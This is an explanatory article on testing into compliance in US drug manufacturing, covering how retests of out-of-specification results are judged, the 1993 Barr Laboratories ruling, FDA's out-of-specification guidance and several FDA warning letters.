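# Testing into Compliance: Retesting After a Failed Quality or Safety Test

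## What a failed test can mean, and when repeating it becomes testing into compliance

Testing into compliance is the practice of repeating a failed test until it passes and then disregarding the failure without scientific justification. The term comes from US drug regulation, and officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were using it by 1992. That year, *FDA Inspectors Told to Closely Evaluate Lab Test Failures*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that the agency was finding firms that tested products until they passed and then released them without adequately explaining why they had dismissed the failures. The practice is possible wherever the party that wants a pass also decides whether to test again. An AI developer that reruns a safety test its model has failed is in much the same position as a drug firm with a bad laboratory result.

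Suppose a firm has just made a batch of tablets. *Definitions*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), defines a batch as a quantity that a firm produces under one manufacturing order in one production cycle and intends to have uniform character and quality. Before the firm may sell the tablets, an analyst runs an assay to measure how much active ingredient they contain, as a percentage of the labelled amount. The analyst grinds perhaps twenty tablets and tests a portion of the powder. The specification, the range set in advance for an acceptable result, is 90 to 110 percent. The result is 89 percent, which is out of specification (OOS). From this result alone, the analyst can't tell whether the tablets are weak or the measurement is wrong.

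### Explanations for one low reading

The fault may lie in the laboratory. An analyst can miscalculate, mis-measure or compare the sample with the wrong reference standard, or an instrument can malfunction, so the tablets may be good despite the failed result. The fault may also lie in production, where an operator added too little of the active ingredient or a machine broke down. Or the process itself may be at fault even though the workers and machines followed it correctly, for example because it prescribed the wrong mixing time. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey sorted out-of-specification (OOS) results into these three categories in 1993, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, the case that shaped later practice. FDA adopted the same categories that July in its *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993).

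The cause of the failure matters beyond this one batch. If an operator or machine caused the error, the firm has to check whatever else that operator or machine handled. If the process is flawed, every batch made the same way is in doubt, including batches that passed.

A test can also fail without anyone having made a mistake. Two careful assays of the same powder seldom give exactly the same figure, and sometimes this variation is enough to put a result outside the limits. *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), an article in the trade journal BioPharm International, gives the standard reasoning that if a firm sets its limits two standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) either side of the mean, about one result in twenty will fall outside them even when nothing is wrong with the product.

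Whether chance can plausibly explain the batch's 89 percent result depends on how precise the method is. Limits of 90 to 110 would sit at two standard deviations only if the standard deviation were five percentage points, and a chemical assay can be far more precise than that. FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), gives a worked example in which seven retests of one sample all fall between 98.8 and 99.1 percent. A method that repeatable will not produce a result of 89 by chance on tablets that contain 99. Scatter is a plausible explanation when the method is noisy or when the true content is close to the limit, though a batch that close to the limit is still a concern.

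### What a second test can settle

Analysts distinguish retesting, which means testing material from the original sample again, from resampling, which means taking new material from the batch and testing that.

A retest is often the right thing to do. If the analyst suspects a dilution error, testing the same powder again can check for it. FDA advises that a second analyst with at least as much experience in the method should often do the retest. If the firm has clear evidence of a laboratory error, the original result is not evidence about the tablets, and the retest result replaces it. The U.S. District Court also accepted retesting when a review of the analyst's work was inconclusive, reasoning that one test cannot firmly establish whether a batch is good or bad. It was stricter about resampling. Except in certain tests whose official methods provide for resampling, a firm needs evidence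 that the original sample did not represent the batch. In one example from the hearing, staff took a sample from the first fifty tablets off the machine when they should have sampled the beginning, middle and end of the run.

By contrast, if the error occurred in production, the reading of 89 is correct, and additional testing alone cannot, in the court's words, "infuse the product with quality".

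Suppose nobody finds an error, and the analyst runs a retest that reads 91. Both figures come from the same powder by the same method, so unless something about the first test sets it apart, they are equally good estimates and the pass does not correct the failure. If the true content is 89.5 percent and the method has a standard deviation of one point, readings of 89 and 91 are both unremarkable, and roughly three assays in ten would read 90 or above. Repeated retesting should therefore produce a pass fairly soon, even though the batch is substandard.

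FDA gives an example with almost the same figures. An initial result of 89 percent and retests of 90 and 91 percent average 90 percent, which meets the specification. But the agency says the two passing results tend to confirm the failing one, because all three are close to the lower limit of the range. Its general position is that a firm that finds no laboratory or calculation error in the first test has no scientific basis for invalidating that result (removing it from the decision) in favour of passing retests.

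*A History of the OOS Problem* sharply criticizes much of what the court and the agency did, mainly the requirement that firms begin an investigation before they retest. Firms must therefore look for the cause of results that may be pure chance, which the article says gives laboratories an intense desire to blame laboratory error and end the investigation. The complaint has some force, because random scatter leaves no evidence for an investigator to find. But it does not justify relying on a single passing retest. By the article's own account, an analyst with one failing and one passing result has two equally valid figures that contradict each other, and needs more retests before having any confidence in the batch.

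### The duties behind the rule

Drug makers must follow the regulations on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the minimum legal standards in the US for making and testing drugs, but FDA's guidance is not binding. A drug made in breach of the regulations is legally adulterated, even if nobody has shown that the tablets themselves are faulty. The eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires every firm to have a quality control unit ("quality unit"), a person or department with the authority to approve or reject each batch.

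Three duties in these regulations bear on the batch at 89 percent:

- **Investigate.** Under section 211.192 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR), which appears as the eCFR's *Production record review*, a firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy and any failure of a batch to meet a specification, whether or not it has already shipped the product. It must extend the investigation to other batches and products that may share the problem, and keep a written record with conclusions and follow-up.
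- **Reject.** Under section 211.165(f), in the eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution*, a firm must reject drug products that fail their specifications.
- **Keep the data.** Under section 211.194, a firm's laboratory records must include complete data from all the tests needed to assure compliance, down to the graphs, charts and spectra from the instruments and the calculations that turned them into a result.

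Meeting one of these duties does not excuse a firm from the others. A firm that throws the batch away still has to find out what went wrong, because tablets already on pharmacy shelves may have the same fault.

A firm must reject a product that fails, but FDA accepts that an initial OOS result does not necessarily mean that the batch fails. How much a single bad reading proves was one of the main disputes in the Barr litigation. The firm must reject the batch only if its investigation confirms the result by tracing it to something that affects the batch's quality. Until then, the firm can legitimately collect more evidence. Testing into compliance abuses this period, because the firm keeps testing until it gets results it likes and disregards the others.

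### Repetition and disregard

FDA describes testing into compliance as "repeated testing until a passing result is obtained", after which the firm disregards the out-of-specification (OOS) results without scientific justification. Its guidance calls this "unscientific and objectionable under CGMP", while the draft had only "objectionable", as the trade magazine PharmTech noted in *FDA's new guidance for industry*. An FDA spokesperson told the news site Outsourcing-Pharma in *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) that the agency added "unscientific" because firms discard OOS results even though these can often accurately reflect the batch.

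The definition has two parts, and it takes both to make the offence.

A firm tests into compliance when it repeats a test until it gets a pass, so that the result decides when testing ends. *A History of the OOS Problem* mentions cases in which managers ordered seven or eight retests in the hope of a pass, but even a single retest is testing into compliance if the firm would have ordered another had it failed. Setting a maximum number of retests in advance does not by itself prevent this. A firm whose procedure allowed up to seven retests and released the batch on the first pass would still be testing into compliance.

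The same thing can happen with tests that give a pass or fail instead of a measured value. A success-run test, for instance, is a demonstration test that a product passes only if all of a fixed number of trials succeed. A firm that restarts the series after each failure until it gets a clean run has abandoned that condition, which is what made a pass meaningful.

The other half of testing into compliance is disregarding the failing result. The crudest way is to leave it out of the records. A firm may also keep the result but explain it away. FDA warned its inspectors in 1993 that products cannot be "tested into compliance" by arbitrarily labelling OOS results as laboratory errors without a proper investigation. A firm can even record the result correctly but ignore it when deciding whether to release the batch. FDA's requirement covers this too, since a firm must report all results, passing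 and suspect, and consider them in its decision about the batch. A similar but older rule for biological products, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tests prior to release required for each lot* (1973), makes every test result count unless the firm establishes that the test was invalid for causes unrelated to the product.

*Testing into Compliance*, an article on a website for manufacturing-quality specialists, summarises an FDA warning letter (a formal notice of violations) that describes an example of testing into compliance. A laboratory measured a product's content and got an out-of-specification result, then got another on a retest. It then tested reprocessed samples, got a result within limits, and invalidated the earlier results without investigating their cause. The letter described the same procedure for finished products and for active ingredients, so this was apparently routine.

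### Three cases at the boundary

Suppose first that the firm with the 89 percent reading has a written procedure for results its laboratory review cannot explain. Under that procedure, a second analyst runs exactly six retests and the quality unit receives all seven results. The analyst stops at six whatever the readings are, so the firm is not testing until it gets a pass. If the quality unit also weighs the 89 along with the retests, this is not testing into compliance, even if the unit releases the batch on good grounds. It would become hard to defend if the unit set the 89 aside and considered only the six retests.

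FDA gives a spilled sample solution as an example of an obvious error. The analyst should document the spill immediately and should not continue an analysis they expect to invalidate later. Otherwise, the analyst could finish the test, keep a passing result, and mention the spill only after a failure. If the analyst stops in time, there is no failing result to disregard, and the repeat is the first proper test. An analyst who recalls a spill only after seeing a failing result is in a much weaker position, because the firm may invalidate a result only if someone observed and documented an event that could reasonably have caused it.

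Lastly, the firm may accept that the tablets are weak and reprocess them. The regulations permit this, but the firm must have written procedures under the eCFR's *Reprocessing*, and the reprocessed material must meet the specification before the firm can use it. A test on that material is a new test of a changed product, so a later 98 does not contradict the original 89, which remains a true finding about the batch before reprocessing. But the product must really have changed, and preparing the sample differently does not change the tablets. The U.S. District Court accepted occasional remixing, the reworking of a powder blend whose ingredients are unevenly spread. However, it regarded a frequent need for remixing as a clear indication that the process was invalid, which cast doubt even on the batches that had passed.

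## The 1993 Barr Laboratories ruling on what counts as a failure

A firm must reject a drug product that fails its specifications, but in 1992 the regulations did not specify whether a single out-of-specification (OOS) result is enough to fail a batch. FDA held that one OOS result fails the batch unless the firm can invalidate the result. Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker with plants in Northvale, New Jersey, and Pomona, New York, disagreed. The dispute went to federal court, where the judge accepted neither position.

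### From inspections to an injunction

FDA investigators inspected Barr's Northvale plant in August and September 1989, then both Northvale and the Pomona plant between May and September 1991 and again in February 1992. After an inspection, investigators give the firm a Form 483, a list of the more serious violations they think they saw. The 1989 form had only six observations, but two of them, that Barr did not investigate failures and did not explain its retests, became central to the later case. By 1992 the investigators had 75 criticisms of Northvale and 47 of Pomona, many of which they had made before.

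Barr sued first, in April 1992, asking for relief from what it called ad hoc regulation. The government sued on June 12. It alleged that Barr had violated the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and wanted the firm to suspend, recall or change numerous products. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey combined the two suits, and Judge Alfred Wolin heard testimony at intervals from August 17 to October 12. Barr was changing its practices during the case, so the evidence covered both its old and new practices.

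*United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (Wolin, 1993), decided on February 4, granted the government a preliminary injunction on some of its demands and refused others. A preliminary injunction is a court order that applies while a case is undecided. The party asking for one must normally show that it will probably win and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order. Under this Act, courts had let the government show instead that the firm had broken the law and might well do so again. Wolin found both. FDA had criticized Barr for at least four years, and the firm had made its improvements only when it faced a lawsuit.

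The judge did not have to decide whether any patient had received a bad tablet, because a breach of current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) is enough to make a drug adulterated. The ruling bound Barr, but other courts did not have to follow it because it came from a single trial court.

### What each side called a failure

The government argued that a batch fails if any individual result is outside the specification, unless the firm can invalidate that result (Wolin's findings of fact, paragraphs 18 and 54). Robert Gerraughty, the government's regulatory expert, reasoned that the procedures of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a nonprofit organization whose drug standards Congress recognizes as official, already allow for variability in the assay and the instrument. On this view, a firm that blames a bad reading on ordinary variation is claiming the same allowance twice.

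Barr read the regulations more liberally. It argued that one bad reading among many measurements of quality was not yet a failure to meet specifications. Barr would consider a batch to have failed only after confirming the reading with further tests, under a procedure it had set in advance.

The government counted every OOS result as a failure, calculated failure rates of between 2.0 and 44.4 percent for 31 of Barr's products, and used them to argue that the manufacturing processes themselves were unsound. The definition of a failure also affected when Barr had to report to FDA, because a firm that discovers a failure in a distributed product must notify the agency within three working days.

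Wolin called the government's rule "extreme", since it would fail a batch over one bad tablet in a million tested. The regulations require an "appropriate laboratory determination" that a batch meets its specifications and allow firms to reprocess material that does not, and Wolin read this wording as leaving room for scientific judgment. The government's own witness, FDA inspector David Mulligan, also agreed that a batch need not fail if reason, logic or science indicates that a result is an anomaly. So in paragraph 21 Wolin held that a result is not a failure if the firm traces it to laboratory error or if retesting overcomes it. He used "failure" only for errors in production and called a single bad reading an "out-of-specification result".

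The million-tablet example is unfair to the government, which accepted that a firm could invalidate a result on good evidence. The two sides disagreed about whether a failing result that nobody could explain should lead to rejection of the batch, as the government wanted, or to more tests, as Barr wanted. Wolin agreed with Barr that a firm may test further, which left the question of how much more testing it takes to overcome a failing result.

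Barr had in the past discarded initial out-of-specification (OOS) results because the retests passed, and at best it had carried out some investigations without documenting them. Judge Wolin found that it had released batches "on the basis of selective data". He declined to rely solely on the government's failure percentages, but he said that the frequency of Barr's OOS results gave him pause. In paragraph 90 he held that a firm may leave a result out of its review of past production only if an investigation has traced it to an error by an analyst or operator. The firm may not exclude a result merely because successful retests have cast doubt on it.

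### Barr's two-out-of-three procedure

By the time of the hearings, Barr had a new written procedure for chemical tests, which Wolin describes in paragraphs 108 to 111. The laboratory investigated each OOS result. If it found a laboratory error, it rejected the result, and Wolin had no objection to that. If the investigation was inconclusive, two other analysts retested the same sample. When both retests passed, Barr averaged them with the original result and released the batch if the average was also within the specification.

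If the results looked inconsistent, the laboratory also applied an outlier test, a statistical check on whether one value is too far from the others to belong with them. If the average was out of specification, Barr took a new sample from the batch and began a formal investigation.

Barr investigated before it retested, kept the failing result in the average and fixed the number of retests in advance. Wolin still rejected the procedure because Barr applied the same two retests to everything. He wrote that the right amount of retesting varies with the history of the product and the batch.

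The expert evidence was heavily against Barr, and some of the most damaging came from its own witness, the statistician Sanford Bolton. He testified that two acceptable retests of the same sample do not justify discarding an OOS result, and he specifically rejected Barr's written protocol. In a textbook, he had also rejected two similar rules: running three assays and keeping the two results closest together, and running two assays and, if they disagree, using a third to decide which to discard.

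Gerraughty cited readings of 89, 91 and 91 percent against a specification of 90 to 110. Their average is 90.3, so Barr's procedure would have passed the batch without requiring anyone to discuss the figures, which Gerraughty thought inappropriate. Mulligan explained that if all three results fall within the instrument's precision, it is a "real gamble" to assume that the true value is 91. Only Christopher Rhodes, Barr's regulatory expert, defended the procedure. Barr also pointed out that other firms used it, but Wolin replied that industry practice must also comply with the regulations.

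A short calculation supports Gerraughty and Mulligan. A 95 percent confidence interval for an average is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 percent of the time. For readings of 89, 91 and 91, the interval runs from about 87.5 to 93.2, so the tablets could meet the lower limit of 90 or miss it by a clear margin.

Another argument against Barr was weaker because it treated the share of tests that pass as the probability that the batch is good. Gerraughty said that a two-in-three chance that the passing result is correct was not enough, and Wolin later wrote of a "sixty-six percent chance" when ordering a recall. Readings of 89, 99 and 99 have the same share of passes as 89, 91 and 91. With a precise method, though, the 89 in the first set probably reflects a mistake, while the second set suggests a batch whose true content is close to the limit.

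Barr had a separate procedure for microbiological assays, which measure a drug by its effect on microorganisms and vary much more than chemical tests. It retested material from each of the three original containers and passed the batch only if every retest result and the average of all results, including the initial ones, were within the specification. Wolin accepted this, on condition that Barr did not go back to ignoring initial results. But he objected to Barr then taking new samples whenever a retest failed.

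### What Wolin required instead

Under paragraph 25, a firm must review the suspect test before it retests. The analyst reports the result to a supervisor, and together they check the notebook, the testing procedure, the calculations and the instrument. They must document each step. Wolin accepted in paragraph 27 that they will sometimes find nothing, because small influences on a test do not always leave evidence, but he still required them to look. Multiple out-of-specification results call for a wider inquiry that involves quality control staff as well as the laboratory. Firms must complete every investigation within thirty business days.

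He conceded in a footnote that investigating and retesting are hard to separate, since testing the same sample again is one way of finding out what happened. The order still matters, because a firm that retests first, gets a pass and then looks for an explanation will already want one that discounts the original failure.

The number of retests a firm should run depends on what the review finds. A few are enough after an analyst's mistake, but an inconclusive review calls for more. In paragraph 40, Wolin left that number to scientific judgment because the USP does not prescribe one. The firm must run enough retests for the new results to overcome the bad one.

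Under paragraph 41, retesting "cannot continue ad infinitum". The firm's procedure must set in advance the point at which testing ends and the firm evaluates the product. If the results are unsatisfactory at that point, the firm must reject the batch. Without this limit, the ruling would come close to permitting testing into compliance, since a firm could keep testing until good results outweighed the bad one. Wolin based the limit on the testimony of Murray Cooper, another of Barr's experts.

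Wolin then warned in paragraph 42 against any inflexible retesting rule for every circumstance. A firm must therefore fix its stopping point in advance without using the same one for everything. It could set a number of retests for each product and type of test, based on how the product has behaved and how precise the test is. Wolin did not explain how to derive the number from that information. He did say in paragraph 56 that a firm cannot justify release when only half or two-thirds of its tests have passed. For example, two results of 89 and two of 92 average 90.5, but the firm still has to test further.

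He also restricted the use of averages. An average can be a better estimate of a batch's strength than any single result, but it hides the variation among results. When some results pass and others fail, a firm that relies on the average must also examine and explain the failures, because the average alone is "highly misleading".

The phrase "testing a product into compliance" appears in a footnote to the rules on retesting. Wolin wrote that once a firm has traced a bad result to production, retesting to bring the product into compliance is unacceptable. FDA's later definition also covers unexplained results.

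Outlier tests, another way of getting rid of a bad result, were also in dispute. In paragraph 35, Wolin barred them for chemical assays, although Bolton had supported their use. The USP expressly allowed the tests for biological and antibiotic assays but did not mention chemical ones, and Wolin took the omission as a prohibition. That argument is weak by itself, because the omission could also mean that the USP had left the matter to the laboratory. His argument in the next paragraph is better: chemical assays are considerably more precise. With a precise method, ordinary variation is less likely to explain a stray reading, so there is more reason to look for a cause and less reason to remove the reading by formula.

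The other method was resampling, which Wolin limited in paragraphs 44 and 45. Under his ruling, suspicion of a bad sample is not enough to justify it. Barr resampled automatically whenever its three-test average failed, a practice Wolin called "reflexive" and "highly suspect".

### Footnote 9 and the seven retests

In footnote 9 of the opinion, Wolin appears to say how many retests are enough to overcome a bad result. He wrote that the conclusion that a bad result has been overcome cannot rest on 3 of 4 or 5 of 6 passing results, "but possibly 7 of 8".

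Wolin's only authority for this was a few lines of testimony from Mulligan, an inspector. The opinion gives no calculation for the figures. Five passes out of six is 83 percent and seven out of eight is 87.5 percent, but Wolin did not explain why the line should fall between them, or which side six out of seven would fall on. The word "possibly" also leaves open whether seven passes are enough.

Even so, a firm can easily turn the footnote into a procedure. One failure followed by seven passing retests makes seven passes out of eight, so a firm with an unexplained OOS result can run seven retests and release the batch if they all pass. Firms had to decide when to stop retesting, and this was the only figure in the opinion that might be high enough. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion* lists "seven out of eight as in the Barr case" as one of four ways to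 decide how much to test. The others are an experienced analyst's scientific estimate, a statistical formula that uses historical estimates, and one that uses data from the sample.

The article says that sample size is the question people most commonly ask a professional statistician, and that it has no simple answer because the number depends on the information available. It also quotes Wolin's warning against inflexible rules alongside the footnote. Requiring seven retests for every product and every test would be an inflexible rule, open to the same objection that defeated Barr's rule of two retests.

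Counting passes also ignores how close the results are to the limit. Suppose the first reading is 89 and all seven retests read exactly 90. The batch has passed seven tests out of eight, but its average is 89.9, below the limit.

*Calculating the Reportable Result from Retest Data*, in Pharmaceutical Technology, gives a worked example that considers the values of the results instead of relying on the Barr figure. The specification is 95.0 to 105.0 percent, the initial result is 94.7, and an investigation finds no cause. The quality unit authorizes six retests, which read 98.0, 97.0, 96.1, 96.5, 97.4 and 96.2. The firm in the example has decided that six passing results out of seven are enough. The article's first method for demonstrating that the firm has isolated the out-of-specification result uses a confidence interval. With the failing result included, the seven figures average 96.6,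 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 95.6 to 97.5, entirely within the specification. This is much better evidence than Barr would have had with 89, 91 and 91, because of the size and spread of the readings as well as their number.

### The products Barr had to withhold, validate or recall

The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Drug Recall at Barr Laboratories* (1993) reported that FDA wanted to shut Barr down temporarily, but Wolin refused. He thought the company had improved enough that he could act against particular products instead.

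Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had validated their manufacturing processes, which means showing that each process will consistently make a product that meets its specifications. Barr had relied on retrospective validation, which uses the record of past batches. But if a firm has dropped failing results or averaged them with passing ones, that record makes the process look more reliable than it is. He held that Barr's studies were invalid to the extent that they depended on its retesting practice. Barr now had to make at least three consecutive batches of each of the 24 products under close control and test them intensively.

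Another 15 products needed the same kind of study, but Barr could keep selling them in the meantime if it followed the court's rules when retesting existing batches and when making and testing new ones. The accompanying order, dated February 5, gave Barr a year to complete all the studies. Wolin denied the government's motion against the three executives it had named as individual defendants.

Barr estimated that the 24 products made up about 40 percent of its annual sales, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Ordered to Cease Distribution of 24 of 58 Products*. Its net sales had already fallen from $60 million in the last six months of 1991 to $33 million in the same period of 1992, partly because it had voluntarily suspended other products in April 1992.

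The government had asked Wolin to order the recall of 15 batches, and he ordered 12 recalled. Eight of these had failed both their initial tests and their retests. Barr had then taken new samples, which passed, and released the batches. Barr argued that the new samples showed whether sample preparation or the random variance of a microbiological assay had caused the earlier failures. Wolin answered that a passing resample alone cannot invalidate earlier failures. Barr had also failed to investigate either the initial results or the retests.

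A ninth batch, of a painkiller containing hydrocodone, failed its finished-product assay. Barr retested it in duplicate and both retests passed, giving the batch two passes out of three.

The remaining three recalls involved content uniformity, a test of how much the dose varies from one tablet to the next. For a batch of aspirin with codeine, Barr tested ten tablets and found one with only 64.8 percent of the labelled codeine. The USP allowed a firm to test 20 more tablets if one of the first ten was moderately out of range, but this one was below the outer limit of 75 percent. Barr tested 50 more, and all passed. Wolin still ordered the recall, although 59 of the 60 tablets had passed, a far higher proportion than seven out of eight. Good results from other tablets do not show that the low result was a mistake, because the test is meant to detect differences between tablets.

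Wolin applied the same reasoning to an antibiotic batch in which three of the first thirty tablets were low and two further sets of thirty passed. Barr had blamed the analyst on the basis of a statistical evaluation. In the last batch, also an antibiotic, Wolin accepted the assay retests because FDA had revised the test method and Barr had documented its reason for retesting. He still ordered the batch recalled because Barr had relied on average results for content uniformity, and averaging hides the differences the test is meant to find.

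Wolin spared three batches. One had failed a requirement introduced after Barr made the batch. Another had passed retests with the correct standards after Barr documented suspected analyst errors, which is the proper way to handle laboratory error.

The decision on the third, a batch of hydroxyzine capsules, is harder to reconcile with the others. Its content uniformity failures had a good explanation, since the analysts had not followed the testing protocol. But Barr blamed the assay failures on mistakes in weighing the capsules' contents without any evidence of such mistakes, and it used a statistical evaluation to exclude the weights. Wolin allowed the release because Barr had investigated thoroughly and had based its decision on all the data together.

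The dispute with FDA ended in a consent order, a court order whose terms the parties negotiate and the judge approves. Wolin issued it on November 7, almost certainly in 1994, since that date fell on a Sunday in 1993. According to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*, Barr had to tell FDA about every OOS result on any suspended product it brought back to market with the agency's approval. This requirement lasted for two years after FDA approved each product's validation.

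The only exception was for results that Barr had clearly documented as laboratory error. Barr had to report all others to FDA, including unexplained results, which its old procedure had averaged with two retests. Each report was due within three working days of determining the cause or 30 days of the initial result, whichever came first.

### The ruling in FDA's 1993 inspection guide

The ruling reached other firms through FDA's inspectors. Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reported that FDA's field managers sent a summary to the agency's district offices in the spring of 1993. The agency also added relevant parts of the decision to a revised inspection guide for quality control laboratories, dated July 1993 and released in August. The guide covered failure investigations, retesting, averaging and powder blend testing, all of which Wolin had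 ruled on.

FDA (1993) wrote the guide for its inspectors, but a firm that expects an inspection has good reason to read it. At an industry workshop, an FDA official named Vogel said that evaluating laboratory data is critical to the agency's assessment of whether a firm complies with CGMP. Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* reports that industry representatives at the same event urged FDA to interpret the Barr decision flexibly. The opinion gave them some grounds for asking, since Wolin had left the number of retests to scientific judgment and had refused to equate one bad result with a failed batch.

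The BioPharm International article on the history of the problem is harsher, blaming "peculiar judicial conclusions" and FDA's subsequent actions for turning a minor quality control problem into a major one. Footnote 9 and the argument from the USP's silence are open to that kind of criticism. But the underlying problem is harder to call minor, because Barr had released eight batches that failed both the first test and the retest, without investigating either result.

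## When a failing result may be thrown out

Under the Barr ruling, a firm could discount a failing result that it had traced to laboratory error. FDA explained what evidence a firm needs for this in its guidance on out-of-specification (OOS) results, published in 2006 and revised in May 2022. FDA was still directing firms to the guidance in December 2025, when its warning letter *Tower Laboratories Ltd* (2025) linked to it as a "level 2 revision". FDA uses level 2 for guidance that makes at most minor policy changes.

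FDA lets a firm invalidate a result only upon "the observation and documentation of a test event" that can reasonably be judged to have caused it. Someone must have noticed and recorded a specific problem with the test, and a general suspicion that the laboratory made a mistake is not enough.

The guidance covers chemical tests, but the binding duty to investigate in section 211.192 also applies to failures in tests for bacteria.

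### Phase I: checking the laboratory's work

In the first phase, laboratory staff check whether the reported figure is accurate. They need to move quickly, because the best evidence is often in the preparations still on the bench. For a tablet assay, the analyst grinds the tablets, dissolves a weighed portion of the powder and dilutes the solution. Any of these preparations can reveal a mistake if it has been kept. FDA therefore wants analysts to compare their results with the specification before discarding anything. An analyst who gets an unexpected result with no obvious explanation should keep the preparations, if they are stable, and tell the supervisor.

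The supervisor should begin without assuming a cause. The supervisor reviews the method with the analyst to confirm that the analyst knew and followed the correct procedure, then examines the raw data for anything unusual. The supervisor also checks the calculations, including whether anyone changed an automated calculation without authorization, and confirms that the instrument was working and that the analyst used suitable reference standards and solvents. The supervisor then compares the method's performance with its past record and documents every check, including those that find no problem.

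Reviewing records can reveal only mistakes that left a trace in them, so the laboratory can also run experiments on the retained solutions. Suppose the assay read 89 percent and the supervisor suspects a dilution error. The analyst can make a fresh dilution from the same stock solution and measure it. If the method is precise and the new result is 99 percent, the first dilution was probably wrong. If the result is 89 percent again, the dilution was probably fine, and the fault lies in an earlier step or in the tablets.

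If Phase I produces clear evidence of a laboratory error, the firm invalidates the result, finds the source of the error and takes steps to prevent it from recurring. If the evidence is unclear, the firm moves to a full investigation. A contract laboratory, which tests products for other companies, gives its data to the manufacturer's quality unit, which then starts the full investigation.

FDA expects laboratory error to be "relatively rare", and regards frequent errors as a sign of poor training, badly maintained equipment or careless work. A firm that keeps blaming its laboratory for failing results is therefore admitting that the laboratory is unreliable, which also casts doubt on its passing results.

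### Phase II: investigating production

The quality unit runs the second phase under a procedure written in advance. It brings in any department that might be involved, such as manufacturing, maintenance or engineering, and every site involved in making the product. The investigators search the production records for a possible cause, find out whether the problem has occurred before, and consider whether it affects batches the firm has already shipped. Their report must state why they investigated, which aspects of manufacturing may have caused the result, the actual or probable cause, and what the firm did about it.

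Sometimes the product's design causes the failure. A formula may tolerate very little variation, or the firm may know too little about a raw material, so quality varies from batch to batch even when everyone follows instructions. In such cases, FDA considers it essential to redesign the product or process.

Phase II often includes more laboratory testing, within limits that the firm has set beforehand.

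### Invalidated, confirmed or inconclusive

If the investigators find a documented testing error that explains the failure, the firm invalidates the result, and the quality unit does not use it to judge the batch. The retest results replace it. The firm keeps the original data in its records with an explanation of the error, initialed and dated by the people involved.

If the investigators instead trace the failing result to something that affects the quality of the batch, they have confirmed the result. The firm must then reject the batch and look for the same fault in other batches and products. In July 2024, Absolutely Natural, a Florida maker of over-the-counter products, rejected a batch that had failed its tests for total microbial count and for the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. FDA's *Absolutely Natural* (2025) still cited the firm for not adequately looking for the source of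 the contamination or checking other batches.

An investigation is inconclusive if it neither finds a cause nor confirms the result. The quality unit then gives the failing result full consideration when deciding what to do with the batch, which it may still release.

A firm has a lot to gain by presenting an inconclusive investigation as a finding of laboratory error. It can then exclude the failing result from its decision, and it avoids both the cost of investigating production and the risk of finding a problem there.

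### What counts as evidence of a testing error

Many assays use a chromatograph, an instrument that separates the ingredients in a small injection of solution and measures each one. If the analyst suspects that the instrument briefly malfunctioned, they can inject the same solution again. Suppose the first injection read 89 and the second reads 99. The tablets, the weighing and the dilution were the same both times, so only the injection or the instrument can account for the difference. FDA warns that brief malfunctions are hard to prove, but it accepts that re-injection can provide strong evidence of one. Nobody needs to have seen a cause, such as an air bubble in the tubing, though an instrument record showing a fault during the first injection would strengthen the case.

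An incompletely extracted tablet is a harder case. The analyst has to dissolve the active ingredient out of the tablet before measuring it, and any that stays behind makes the tablet look weak. Where possible, the analyst can extract the same tablet again. If more of the drug comes out, the first reading was too low, and the firm may be able to invalidate it. But the firm also has to find out why the extraction was incomplete. If the analyst shook the flask too briefly, that was a mistake in one test. If the analyst followed the method exactly, the method is inadequate, and other results obtained with it are in doubt.

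Tablets made by Intas Pharmaceuticals, an Indian manufacturer, had repeatedly tested too weak during storage. Intas changed how it prepared the samples, got different results, and attributed the low readings partly to incomplete extraction. In *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026), FDA did not deny that extraction was a problem, but asked why the firm had not discovered this when it first validated the method, and why two batches still failed with the revised method. Intas had tested all its distributed batches still within their shelf life and reported that they met the specification. That is evidence in its favour, but it doesn't explain the two failures.

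FDA wants an analyst who spills some of the solution to record the spill and stop the test at once, because an analyst who finished the test would probably keep a passing result. A failing result may seem to meet the standard for being thrown out, since somebody saw the spill and it could well have caused the reading, but the spill would then probably be used only to reject failures.

By contrast, Rhyz Analytical Labs, a contract laboratory in Utah, identified no specific event when it investigated microbial contamination in a customer's product. It gave the root cause as "unknown laboratory error" and also concluded that there had been "contamination of an unknown source". According to FDA's *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025), the laboratory accepted this conclusion in at least five investigations and relied on retest data without first adequately investigating where the contamination came from.

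An unknown error cannot meet the standard, because nobody can judge whether it could have caused the result. The laboratory also cannot correct it. Rhyz listed retraining its analysts as a corrective action without establishing that they had done anything wrong. If a contract laboratory blames an unknown error of its own and the customer accepts this, the customer has no reason to search its factory for the bacteria.

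### Errors that leave no trace

The obvious objection is that mistakes often go unnoticed. An analyst can misread a scale or leave residue in a flask without knowing it, and Judge Wolin conceded that small influences on a test do not always leave evidence. A rule that requires an observed event will therefore prevent some wrong results from being thrown out.

FDA accepts this consequence but does not require the firm to reject the batch. In the guidance's example, the initial result is 89.5 percent, below the lower limit of 90, and seven retests all come out close to 99. The firm finds no laboratory error and nothing unusual in its review of production. The process has a good history, and the batch's other results, including those for content uniformity and tablet dissolution, agree with the retests. FDA says the quality unit might then conclude that the 89.5 did not reflect the batch's true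 quality, and might release the batch.

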